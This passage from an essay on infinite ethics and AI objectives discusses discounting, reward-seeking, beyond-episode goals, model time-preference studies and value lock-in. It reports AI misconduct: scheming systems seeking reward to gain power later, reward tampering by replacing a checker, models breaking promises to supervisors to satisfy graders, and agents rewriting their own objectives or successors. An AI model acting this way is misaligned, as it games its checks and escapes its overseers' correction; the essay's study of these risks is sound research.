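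A designer could instead count only what the agent can causally affect. In Bostrom's example, raising one person's well-being from 1 to 2 counts as a gain of 1, even in an endless row of people whose total well-being is undefined.

Bostrom finds the restriction agreeable but objects that it doesn't cure infinitarian paralysis. A reasonable agent should give some probability to physical theories on which it can affect infinitely many people, and the expected value of its effects is then undefined. A designer could exclude everything outside the agent's future light cone, the region that a signal from the agent could reach without travelling faster than light. But if the agent then discovered a way to affect people outside that region, it would ignore any harm it did to them. And in some cosmologies, such as a spatially infinite universe that goes through endless cycles, the light cone itself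 contains infinitely many people.

He also objects that the restriction requires people to do good even when doing so does not increase the value of the world. That requirement is awkward for a moral theory based on total value, but it should worry an engineer less, because a controller can choose well without a theory of what makes whole worlds good.

| What the objective counts | People the agent helps but never observes | Infinitely many people it can't affect | Infinitely many people it can affect |
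|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's observations | ignored | ignored unless observed | ignored unless observed |
| The world as modelled | counted | counted, but the total needs a rule | counted, but the total needs a rule |
| The agent's effects | counted | ignored | counted, but the difference needs a rule |

### Predictable effects

Tarsney and Wilkinson defend a rule that has much of the same effect as the causal restriction but sets no fixed boundary. It compares two acts at each location, which can be a person or a point in space and time. For each location and each level of value, we multiply the value by how much the choice of act changes the probability of that value occurring there. We then add up the results. The rule ranks the acts only if the sum is the same whatever order we add the results in.

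The rule ignores locations with the same probabilities under both acts, even if the choice of act changes what actually happens there. For example, random fluctuations may go on producing conscious brains for ever after the stars have died and usable energy has run out. Moving an object today might slightly alter gravity and so change which brains appear. A strict causal restriction would have to count these effects, but this rule ignores them because nobody can predict them, which leaves the probabilities the same whatever we do.

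The rule can also handle some predictable infinite effects. If an act raises the probability that an infinite happy population will exist from 50 to 51 per cent, each possible person with a well-being of 1 adds 0.01 to the sum. The sum is infinite in whatever order the terms are added, so the act is better. This infinite gain also outweighs any finite loss. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept this form of fanaticism as part of any such theory.

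But if the population would contain infinitely many people with a well-being of 1 and infinitely many with −1, the terms are 0.01 and −0.01, and their sum depends on the order in which they are added. The rule also can't rank an act that makes a society with well-being levels of (2, 6, 2, 6, ...) slightly more likely and one with (3, 4, 3, 4, ...) slightly less likely, even though the first society has the higher average.

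Tarsney and Wilkinson consider what this means for longtermism, roughly the view that the value of our acts depends mainly on their effects on the far future. They argue that the difficult cases may be the ones longtermists care about. Reducing the risk of human extinction, for example, slightly raises the probability that our descendants will create new universes or simulate infinitely many minds. Infinite stakes strengthen the case for longtermism if we can compare such effects, but if we can't, our most important options may be incomparable. They hope that such incomparability is rare, but admit that nobody yet knows the correct theory.

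If an agent's program simply picks the first option on its list in such cases, then that is its implicit resolution.

### Adding up over growing regions

Expansionist theories get further by using the positions of events in space and time. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, describes one version. We choose a starting point p and add up all the value within a distance r of it. World A is better than world B if, for every starting point, there is some distance beyond which

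sum over all points x within r of p of [value at x in A − value at x in B] > 0

however large r becomes.

In his example, one world has a happy life at every whole-number position in space at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the other has happy lives only at time 0. Both worlds contain infinitely many happy lives. If space has one dimension and we start from position 0 at time 0, the first world has 148 happy lives within a distance of 10 and the second has 21. Within a distance of 100, the counts are 15,608 and 201. The first world stays ahead from any starting point, so it is better.

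Expansionism does not discount distant places. Swapping the values at two points doesn't change the totals once the region includes both, so finite anonymity holds for places. However, an agent could improve the world by moving happy people closer together, even if nobody benefited, but only if it could move infinitely many people.

To build an expansionist agent, a designer would have to settle several further questions:

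- **How to match places in different futures.** Wilkinson uses their positions relative to past events that both futures share. This can fail if the futures differ in the structure of space and time.
- **Where to locate a life.** A life could count at the time and place of birth, for example, or at the midpoint of all the positions the person ever occupies.
- **How to measure distance.** Wilkinson combines space and time by treating one second as equal to the distance light travels in a second. He notes that other weightings would give the same results in his examples.
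- **Where to start.** Suppose every position to the left of 0 has a value of 1, every position to the right has −1, and 0 itself has 0. Starting from position −5, the total settles at 10, and starting from position 5, it settles at −10. Wilkinson's version therefore can't rank this world against an empty one. Bostrom, in a related proposal, centres the region on the agent, but then two agents in different places can disagree about which world is better.
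- **Whose measurements to use.** According to the theory of relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much time separates two events. Wilkinson shows that existing expansionist theories can therefore give different rankings for different observers, which he considers absurd. He argues that a modified theory avoids this.

The designer also has to decide how to combine sums with probabilities. According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius's approach takes the expected value at each location and then adds up those values, while Wilkinson's adds up the differences within each possible outcome and then takes the expectation.

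These methods can give different results. Suppose people live at places 1, 2, 3 and so on, and someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, person 1 loses 1 and person 2 gains 2. If it happens on the second, person 2 loses 5 and person 3 gains 6. In general, if it happens on toss k, person k loses 2^(k+1) − 3 and the next person gains one more than that. The net gain is therefore 1 whichever toss lands heads. But person 1 has an expected loss of 1/2, person 2 of 1/4, person 3 of 1/8, and so on, for a total expected loss of 1. So the gamble is worth 1 if we add up within outcomes first and −1 if we take expected values at each place first.

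### Finite models of a finite universe

This work may seem unnecessary if nothing infinite is involved. Hibbard argues that designers can avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets by defining AI systems using only finite sets, which he considers adequate for our finite universe.

The best argument for Hibbard's approach is that it makes the agent's objective computable in principle. His agent considers only programs with finitely many states and gives an n-bit program a starting weight of 2^(−n). For any finite history, some program simply lists the observations. If that program is n bits long, its score is 2^(−n), because it predicts the history with certainty. Any longer program scores lower, because it has a lower starting weight and can't predict the history better than that. The agent can therefore find the most probable program by checking the finitely many programs of at most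 n bits. This would take far too long in practice, as Hibbard acknowledges, but AIXI can't complete its calculation even in principle.

But finitely many states do not guarantee a finite total, so Hibbard's agents still need to discount future utility. His approach also gives worlds with infinitely many states a probability of zero, which no evidence could change. The premise that our universe is finite is also doubtful, since Wilkinson reports that current physics predicts an infinite universe with infinitely many valuable events.

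### Limits on reachable value

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that the part of the universe we can affect contains only finite value, and that the rest is irrelevant to our decisions. Their argument does not require the whole universe to be finite.

Their argument relies on three physical limits. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so even a traveller moving at the speed of light could never reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. Time is also limited, because matter will eventually decay and black holes will evaporate, leaving isolated particles that can't support life or computation. Finally, a finite region with finite energy can store only finite information. They estimate the limit for the reachable universe at about 8 × 10^121 bits. The number of distinguishable outcomes is therefore finite, and any real-valued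 utility function on a finite set has a maximum.

Sandberg and Manheim answer the objection that one good can be infinitely better than another by arguing that finite numbers can still represent this ranking if there is a limit M on the quantity of each good. Suppose any amount of A is better than any amount of B, and any amount of B is better than any amount of C. We can give each unit of C a value of 1, each unit of B a value of M + 1, and each unit of A a value of (M + 1)². (They use M² + 1 for A, which is too low. If M is 1, an A is then worth 2, while a B and a C together are worth 3.) These values preserve the order of guaranteed outcomes but, like all real-valued utilities, can't represent a preference for any chance of an A, however small, over a guaranteed B.

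Sandberg and Manheim respond to such preferences by arguing that extremely small probabilities are meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could convince anyone that the event had happened. But the probability that current physics is wrong is much too large for this argument to apply.

There is a good case that physics would have to be wrong in several ways at once. The event horizon depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. For the horizon to exist, dark energy's ratio of pressure to density must stay below −1/3, and measurements put it at −0.98 ± 0.06. Even without dark energy, the decay of matter would still limit how long life could last. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation could perform unlimited computation on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled. This fails in an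 accelerating universe, because the temperature never falls below a certain minimum.

Still, Sandberg and Manheim concede that any probability of being wrong makes the expected value infinite, and Carlsmith (2022) considers this enough to keep the problem relevant to practical decisions in *On infinite ethics*. They reply that we need not maximise expected value here. One reason to maximise it is that gains and losses tend to even out over many gambles, but we face only one gamble on which physical laws are true. This is a reasonable reply for a person, but a designer who accepts it has to build an agent that does not maximise an unbounded expected value, for instance by giving it a bounded utility function.

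Another exception doesn't require new physics. Sandberg and Manheim ignore the brains that might form after the stars die, since we can't influence their distribution. But they admit that destroying space and time would prevent all those brains from existing, so an act that might do this could have infinite stakes.

The other exception comes from decision theories that count what an act is evidence for as well as what it causes. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people almost identical to us face almost identical choices, and what we choose is evidence about what they choose. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that even a small credence in such a theory could give our choices infinite stakes. Sandberg and Manheim find it somewhat perverse to use these theories against their own conclusion, because people usually defend the theories by citing the good consequences of following them.

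Growth of 2 per cent a year would multiply the value of the economy by 10^860 in 100,000 years. Sandberg and Manheim argue that long-run growth can't be exponential, because the matter we can reach grows at most with the cube of time. If they are right, discounting is safer, because any discount factor below 1 eventually outweighs the growth in rewards. But it is also harder to justify. If the total value we can affect has a finite limit, the sum of rewards is finite even with γ equal to 1, so a designer who is certain of this can't defend discounting by saying that the sum would otherwise be infinite.

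## Whether a trained system inherits the horizon of its training

An objective function settles questions about infinite worlds only for a system that pursues it, and training does not guarantee that a system will. Training uses the return to adjust a network, and the network ends up with whatever goals those adjustments produce, if any. A designer who sets γ to 0.99 might get a system that cares 1 per cent less about each step than about the one before, one that cares about all steps equally, or one with no settled attitude to time.

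### When a discount is only a tool

Engineers can object to reading an ethical view into a discount factor, since they often intend it only as a tool for making the mathematics work. DeepMind's team, for instance, judged its Atari agent by undiscounted scores.

The objection fails for a planner that maximises the stated return while it runs. Such a program predicts the results of each plan and carries out the plan with the highest return. It has no other objective that the discount could serve. If its γ leads it to choose a tiny reward now over an endless run of large rewards later, calling γ a tool doesn't change that choice. AIXI is a planner of this kind, but it uses a horizon instead of γ.

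The objection is much stronger for networks trained by policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use for language models. The network acts, and the training algorithm calculates the return that follows and makes those actions more probable if the return was better than expected. The discount γ affects only the size of this adjustment. With γ at 0.99, a reward that comes 69 steps after an action strengthens the action half as much as an immediate reward would. After training, the network chooses actions without calculating a return or using γ, so its choices depend on what it has learned to value.

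DQN falls somewhere in between, since it acts on its network's estimates of discounted returns.

### Systems that value their reward

Training might produce a system that cares about the return itself. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such systems "reward-on-the-episode seekers". He agrees that reinforcement learning does not produce them by definition, but thinks it natural to expect goals close to reward, for two reasons. Such goals lead to highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a system that understands how its training works. Trainers can also often detect and penalise goals that differ from reward. For example, a system that values curiosity will sometimes explore when exploring earns no reward.

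The strength of this argument depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum. He compares a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind with one whose employees drink martinis at lunch. At the second firm, keeping a job is much weaker evidence of what an employee wants.

A system that valued its return would inherit the designer's settings. A language model trained without a discount on single responses would care equally about every step of its response and not at all about anything later. It could also shorten that horizon by ending its response early. If someone asked it to choose between two endless futures for humanity, it would choose only on the basis of which answer it believed the grader would score higher.

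The reward bound is less secure. Suppose a checker gives a reward of at most 1. A system that values passing this check can never gain more than 1. But a system that values whatever number the reward process records might gain more by replacing the checker with a program that outputs a billion. Carlsmith makes a related distinction between valuing reward under a fixed process and valuing it under whatever process is in use.

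### Reward that shapes behaviour without becoming a goal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks that reward will usually not become a trained system's goal. His *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. When the button is pressed, the robot's network is probably processing information about trash, so the reward strengthens its routines for recognising trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn that pressing the button itself would produce reward. But its training has never strengthened any tendency to seek reward for its own sake, so it has no particular reason to press the button.

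Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that this is no reason to expect reward maximisers in particular, because training selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red one, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not generally try to maximise their own. Carlsmith suggests that evolution may not have optimised people very thoroughly for fitness, and that much longer selection might produce creatures that do pursue it. Evolution therefore shows that selection need not produce a maximiser, but gives little idea of how often it will.

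Turner also argues that the convergence theorems of reinforcement learning do not help. They guarantee the best policy only if the agent keeps learning about every relevant action, and a real agent that tried them all would soon destroy itself.

If Turner is right, the discount, the episode limit and the reward bound influence what a system learns without becoming part of its values. With γ at 0.99, a result a thousand steps away has almost no effect on training, so the robot may be bad at planning that far ahead, but it may still value a tidy room then as much as one now. A reward bound helps limit how much one success changes the network, but the robot could still care about any number of tidy rooms. Its attitude to an endless series of them would depend on how its concern for tidiness extends to cases that never came up in training.

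Turner's essay covers policy-gradient methods. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. In a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner also withdraws an argument that assumed agents would form other goals before they learned what reward is. Language models encounter text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to seek reward from the start.

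He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He thinks the cheating researchers have observed, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program, mostly shows models finding unintended ways to pass a task rather than pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

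### Goals that outlast the episode

*Scheming AIs* is mainly about systems that seek reward during training in order to gain power later. Such systems need beyond-episode goals, which concern what happens after the period that training directly pressures them to care about. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a system to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes, but it learns the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time.

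During training, pursuing this goal might get as much reward as pursuing the intended one. The trainers adjust the network only in response to what happens within ten minutes, so nothing that happens later can directly count against the goal. Training might even favour the longer goal if it is simpler to represent, or tolerate it if training has enough slack. Carlsmith again cites evolution as a precedent. It has been running for only a few billion years and never selected for effects a trillion years ahead, yet some people try to influence the future on that scale.

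A beyond-episode goal can be modest, such as a project's success next week. But "as many coins as possible over all time" has no discount, end or limit, so it raises the original problem of infinite worlds. The time limit kept the sums finite during training, but the trained system would have to compare endless futures without it. It might adopt something like the overtaking rule, or copy a discount from the human writing in its training data. It might also behave like Hutter's lazy agent, always investing in ways to get more coins later and never collecting any.

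The length of an episode can also be misleading. Carlsmith distinguishes the period that designers call an episode from the period that training gives the system an incentive to care about. Training that lasts from January to July can't directly punish a system for ignoring effects more than six months away, but it may still do so for effects well beyond a single labelled episode.

Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent can either take 1 for itself each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. Each day is a separate episode. Simple policy-gradient agents learned to take the 1. But with some settings, agents using Q-learning, the method behind DQN, learned to give about 90 per cent of the time, even though their algorithm ignored rewards on later days. According to Carlsmith, this happens because the algorithm tracks the average reward for each action. An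 agent that usually gives has usually received a gift from the day before, so the algorithm credits some of that gift to giving. The agent therefore behaves as though its objective included tomorrow's reward, although it covers only today's.

| Setting | If the system values its return | If reward only shapes its behaviour | If it learns a goal that outlasts the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | becomes the system's own discount | weakens the influence of delayed results on learning | need not affect the goal |
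| Episode limit | nothing after the end matters | later results don't affect learning, but the system may still care about them | the goal extends past the limit |
| Reward bound | caps what the system can gain, unless it can change how the reward works | helps to limit adjustments, not what the system can value | the goal may have no upper limit |

### Evidence of reward-seeking

When a grader rewards what the developers want, it is hard to tell which of the two a model is trying to satisfy. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by training two copies of a model on invented documents to change what they believed. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between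 keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. In a set of coding tests, the models also became more responsive to the grader over the course of training, while their responsiveness to other authorities changed comparatively little.

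This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model care more about what its grader rewards, but weaker evidence that reward becomes the final goal. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish a system that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective. These systems could treat endless futures in opposite ways, since the first might care about nothing after the episode and the second mainly about what comes later. The experiment also doesn't measure the models' horizon, because it varied what the grader rewards but not when the reward arrives.

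Breaking a promise in order to finish a task also doesn't meet Turner's own test for what would show he was wrong. He requires a system that has had ordinary training and tries to influence the reward signal itself. More than 70 per cent of the time, it must also choose reward without completing the task.

### How language models trade off money over time

Researchers can also set the training objective aside and ask models to choose between earlier and later outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered language models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model considered as good as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the model gives money at that delay a weight of one half.

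Mazeika and colleagues then compared two kinds of discount curve, leaving out models whose answers were too inconsistent. GPT-4o's weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the weight after n months is 1/(1 + kn) for some constant k, while a geometric curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve generally fitted larger models better. They take this to imply that larger models place considerable weight on future value.

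If k is 0.05, money 60 months away has a weight of 1/4. A hyperbolic discounter gives money 100 years away a weight of about 1/61, whereas a geometric discounter with the same weight at 60 months gives it about one in a trillion. Over an infinite future, the geometric weights have a finite sum but the hyperbolic ones do not. A model that followed the hyperbolic curve for ever would therefore assign infinite value to both (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...), the problem that discounting was supposed to solve.

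But the data stop at 60 months. A model might follow the hyperbolic curve until then and a geometric one afterwards, or ignore everything after a century. All of these would produce the same answers in the experiment. Choices about money are also poor evidence of how much someone values well-being at different times. Someone can invest $1,000 today, so they may prefer it to a slightly larger sum next year even if they think the well-being of people next year matters just as much.

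*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model chose between small sums of money at different dates. The model then said that it had no use for money and no personal preferences, and that it had estimated its answer from the discount rates people commonly show in such experiments. Models' explanations of their own answers may be wrong, but if this one was right, the experiment measured the model's knowledge of human impatience rather than its own preferences.

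Other results suggest that language models' time preferences differ from people's and are unstable. Using a standard questionnaire, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) that models had a discount rate k below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. If k is measured per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, a sum 30 days away keeps at least 87 per cent of its value for the models and about 72 per cent for people. Reasoning step by step made a small model less patient but a larger one more patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not consistently become more willing to wait as the premium for waiting rose or the delay shortened.

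Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. If the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time, mainly because it favoured options in a certain position on the page. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones made the sensible choice at least 95 per cent of the time. For a model like Qwen3-4B, a preference for the ten-year option in this test is weak evidence of concern for the future.

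### Attitudes to enormous stakes

The St Petersburg gamble tests how models respond to unlimited prizes. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models how much they would pay for a ticket whose possible prizes are $2, $4, $8 and so on. At least 25 models named a finite price. The median price was $10 or $20, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers.

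A second test counts against the apparent explanation for this behaviour, that the models act on a bounded utility function. When Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, at least 25 of the models bid around $21, the exact expected payout. Many models therefore offered more for the limited game than for the original, although the limited game never pays more. No agent with a fixed utility function that increases with money would do that. More plausibly, the models gave a conventional answer to the original game, which is a famous puzzle, and calculated an answer to the limited game because they could solve it.

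Mazeika and colleagues measured attitudes to larger quantities of a good, such as lives saved. They found that a logarithmic curve often fitted very well:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If an agent's utility is ln N, where N is the number of lives, each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. The agent would value a St Petersburg ticket that pays in lives the same as 4 certain lives, because the ticket's expected utility is 2 ln 2, which equals ln 4.

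However, a logarithm has no upper bound. If the prizes are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the last, every possible number of tosses contributes ln 2 to the expected value of ln N, and the sum is infinite again. An agent that really had logarithmic utility would therefore be fanatical about some gambles. But the curve describes choices between ordinary finite quantities, and a bounded function could match it over that range and level off beyond it.

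The same study found that models do not value all lives equally. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. This violates finite anonymity for people, because moving a benefit from one person to another can change the score. No discount factor or reward bound directly explains this preference. The researchers suspect that the values different models share come largely from their pretraining text. That text might also be a source of the models' attitudes to time.

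### Consistency across questions

These measurements would be more informative if a model's answers came from a single set of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues argue that they increasingly do. They asked 23 models to choose between two possible states of the world at a time, drawn from a set of 500, and fitted a utility to each state, allowing for some randomness in the answers. For the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen states formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) was below 1 per cent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same kind of test on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. But the paper is about a gap between these utilities and how models behave.

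*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models how much a person with stated preferences would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This shows that good performance on pairwise choices need not carry over to numerical judgments, which matters because an agent needs more than a ranking of outcomes to decide between gambles. It doesn't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent, since they were judging someone else's.

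*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews studies in which models' answers to questionnaires about values changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the required format of the answer. A single experiment therefore can't establish what a model values in general.

### What finite tests can show about endless futures

A researcher could ask a model directly to choose between endless streams such as (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1000, 1, 1, ...). The answer would matter because people might act on the model's advice. A single bad answer could also show that the model violates a principle such as Pareto.

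No finite set of answers could show that a model satisfies Pareto for all streams. A model might detect an improvement at any of the first thousand steps but miss one at the millionth. And a model that correctly states a principle when asked about infinite ethics might not follow it when planning a long project.

Forced choices also make it difficult to test completeness. Mazeika and colleagues told models to answer only "A" or "B", so a model could not say that two options were incomparable. If it chose each option half the time, it might consider them equally good or be unable to rank them. A researcher could improve one option slightly and ask again, which should break a tie but may make no difference if the options are incomparable. This test would be useful for pairs such as (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...), which the overtaking rule leaves unranked.

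### Published behaviour specifications

Developers can try to influence a model's values more directly by writing them down. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training to generate examples and rank responses. Its primary author is Amanda Askell, who proved the result mentioned earlier about incomparable infinite worlds. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Scheming AIs*, also wrote significant parts of it.

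If such a document contains a principle about future people or enormous stakes, that principle can therefore affect which answers about endless futures the model learns to give. Where the document gives no guidance, the ranking depends on the grader's judgment.

Azar reports that the constitution mostly replaces rigid rules with reasoning from principles, but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. A model that treats such a ban as absolute will not break it for a tiny chance of an infinitely good future. This prevents fanaticism about the forbidden act without requiring a limit on utility. But the bans don't guide choices between permitted acts, so a model could obey all of them and still be fanatical in those choices.

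OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes an earlier version as a five-level chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority. Under such an arrangement, a user or developer could tell a model how much to discount the future.

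*EconEvals* (2025) tests whether models can follow an instruction to discount at a particular rate. It asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and a different sum up to five years later, and in some versions it specifies the user's annual interest rate. A model that follows the instruction perfectly will use the specified rate, whether 2 per cent or 20 per cent, regardless of the discount factor γ its developers used in training.

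Developers can also intervene inside the network. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Qwen3-4B related to short and long time horizons. Strengthening that pattern multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, without changing the model's training objective. Strengthening it further made the model's writing worse.

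## Whether a default could last into the far future

A discount factor of 0.99 per year does little harm in a system that people replace after a year or two, but it would matter far more in one that manages resources for centuries. The table shows how much of the weight an agent gives to the future lies beyond a given date.

| Discount factor per year | Share of the weight after 1,000 years | Share after 1,000,000 years |
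|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 (0.004 per cent) | about 10^−4365 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | about 3 × 10^−435 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, an agent would give up everything after the first million years for a gain today too small to measure. Raising the factor to 0.999 multiplies the share of total weight placed on everything after year 1,000 by about 8,500.

A default can last into the far future only if something preserves it. Developers might copy it from each system to the next, an agent might protect its own objective, or an institution might enforce it. All of this assumes that trained systems inherit such settings, which is uncertain.

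### Copying from one system to the next

Developers reuse training code, reward functions and graders because rewriting them takes time and makes new results harder to compare with old ones. AI systems that help with the research usually start from the same code.

So far, copying has not preserved defaults for long. The Atari agents discounted future rewards, but about a decade later nearly all frameworks for training language models did not, because a discount would have penalised long answers. Even if a new system copies γ, it will discount the same period of time by a different amount if its steps are longer or shorter.

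Practical pressure changes only defaults that affect measured performance. Suppose an AI system chooses the settings for its successor by trying several and keeping the one with the best test scores. If the tests last a month, it will correct a discount that spoils month-long projects. But it has no reason to correct a ranking of futures that differ only after a thousand years, because settings that differ only in that ranking get the same score. Testing is therefore least likely to change the parts of an objective that settle questions about infinite worlds.

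A model that grades another model's answers can also pass on how much weight it gives to later outcomes relative to earlier ones, even if no one copies a discount factor. If an older model grades a newer one's advice about long-term plans, the newer model may learn to rank those plans as the older one does. That ranking would not appear in the code as a discount factor that an engineer could change.

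### Whether an agent would keep its objective

An agent that can rewrite its own objective or design its successor judges each possible change by its current objective. If its discounting is time-consistent, its later choices will already be the best by that objective, so a new objective can only lead to choices it now considers equal or worse. An exception is when other agents would treat it better for having a different objective.

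A hyperbolic discounter has a reason to change how it discounts. For example, the agent that prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30 will reverse that preference when day 30 arrives. It can prevent the reversal by attaching today's weights to fixed dates, so that day t always has a weight proportional to 1/(1 + t). This makes the agent far more patient later. On day 30, a reward on the following day will count 31/32 as much as an immediate one, instead of half as much.

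Self-modification can also shorten an agent's view of the future. Suppose an agent always counts the next 100 years equally and ignores the rest. If it is never modified, then in year 90 it will care about what happens up to year 190. But today it cares only about years 1 to 100, so it has reason to build a successor that cares about only those years. The successor would have a fixed end date instead of a moving horizon, and would be willing to use up every resource by year 100.

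Even an agent that wants to keep its objective may not give up much reward to do so. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per year and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total value today of all rewards after year 1,000 is at most 0.0043. The agent would give up no more than that to keep its objective in force after year 1,000.

| Objective | What the agent would do if it could rewrite it | The most it would pay today to protect it after year 1,000 |
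|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 per year | keep it | 0.0043 |
| The next 100 years, moving forward | fix the end at year 100 | nothing |
| One episode of 10 years | keep it until the end | nothing |
| Long-run average reward | keep it | any finite amount, to prevent a permanent fall in the average |

Impatient agents therefore have little reason to preserve their impatience into the distant future, but that little may be enough if preserving it takes few resources.

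### Institutions that preserve values

Lock-in is a state in which some values keep shaping the future for a very long time and are hard to change. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme lock-in possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think institutions run by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

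Storing the values is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a file has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority version, the chance that most of them are damaged is about 0.03 per cent, and with five copies it is about 0.001 per cent. Errors are not independent if a meteor hits the building, so the institution would also need copies in many places. These methods could preserve an entire artificial mind, so they could also preserve a discount factor, which is only a few digits long.

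Keeping the institution's members loyal to the stored values is harder. People seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits and intuitions, and if AGI systems do the same, new experiences could gradually change their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that whenever a difficult question arises, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it about the situation and ask what to do. It could also take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different backgrounds.

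William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes an AGI that enforces a constitution indefinitely, with copies of the original AGI checking its later versions. This procedure would preserve accidental defaults along with deliberate choices. Suppose the constitution requires the AGI to promote the welfare of future generations but doesn't specify how to compare endless futures. The copies of the original would have to fill the gap with whatever ranking their training had given them, and every later version would have to agree with that ranking, even though nobody had discussed it.

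Lock-in can happen in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years but use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. But if each period carried a 5 per cent risk of failure, the chance of getting through all 17 would be only about 42 per cent, and it would fall towards zero if the series continued. The leaders' power could last indefinitely only if the risk fell quickly enough from one period to the next. If the risk started at 5 per cent and halved each period, their power would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever.

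Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information could be stored and that an institution that already dominates the world could be defended, but they are less sure that the institution could avoid all drift in its values. They argue only that lock-in is feasible, and think perhaps almost nobody would choose a goal they could never revise. MacAskill goes further and considers persistent effects from events in our lifetimes fairly likely, because people have often tried to entrench their power and ideologies.

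How much an institution discounts the future affects how much it wants lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues note that securing stability would be critical for values that don't discount and always benefit from more resources. An institution with a γ of 0.99 has much less to gain from it. It might still acquire lasting stability as a by-product, since leaders who wanted to stay safe during their own lifetimes would have to make much of the initial investment anyway. Extending the protection for much longer might then take few additional resources.

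### Competition from more patient agents

A well-preserved default will lose influence if the agents that have it lose their resources. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that when people differ in patience, the most patient end up owning all the capital. Becker proved this for a standard economic model in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980).

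Suppose capital earns a return of r per year. A household with an annual discount factor β builds up its capital if β(1 + r) is above 1 and runs it down if below 1. As patient households save, capital becomes more plentiful and the return falls, until β(1 + r) equals 1 for the most patient households. If their discount factor is 0.99, the return settles at about 1.01 per cent. A household with a factor of 0.98 would need a return of about 2.04 per cent to keep its capital steady, so it spends its capital and eventually lives on wages alone.

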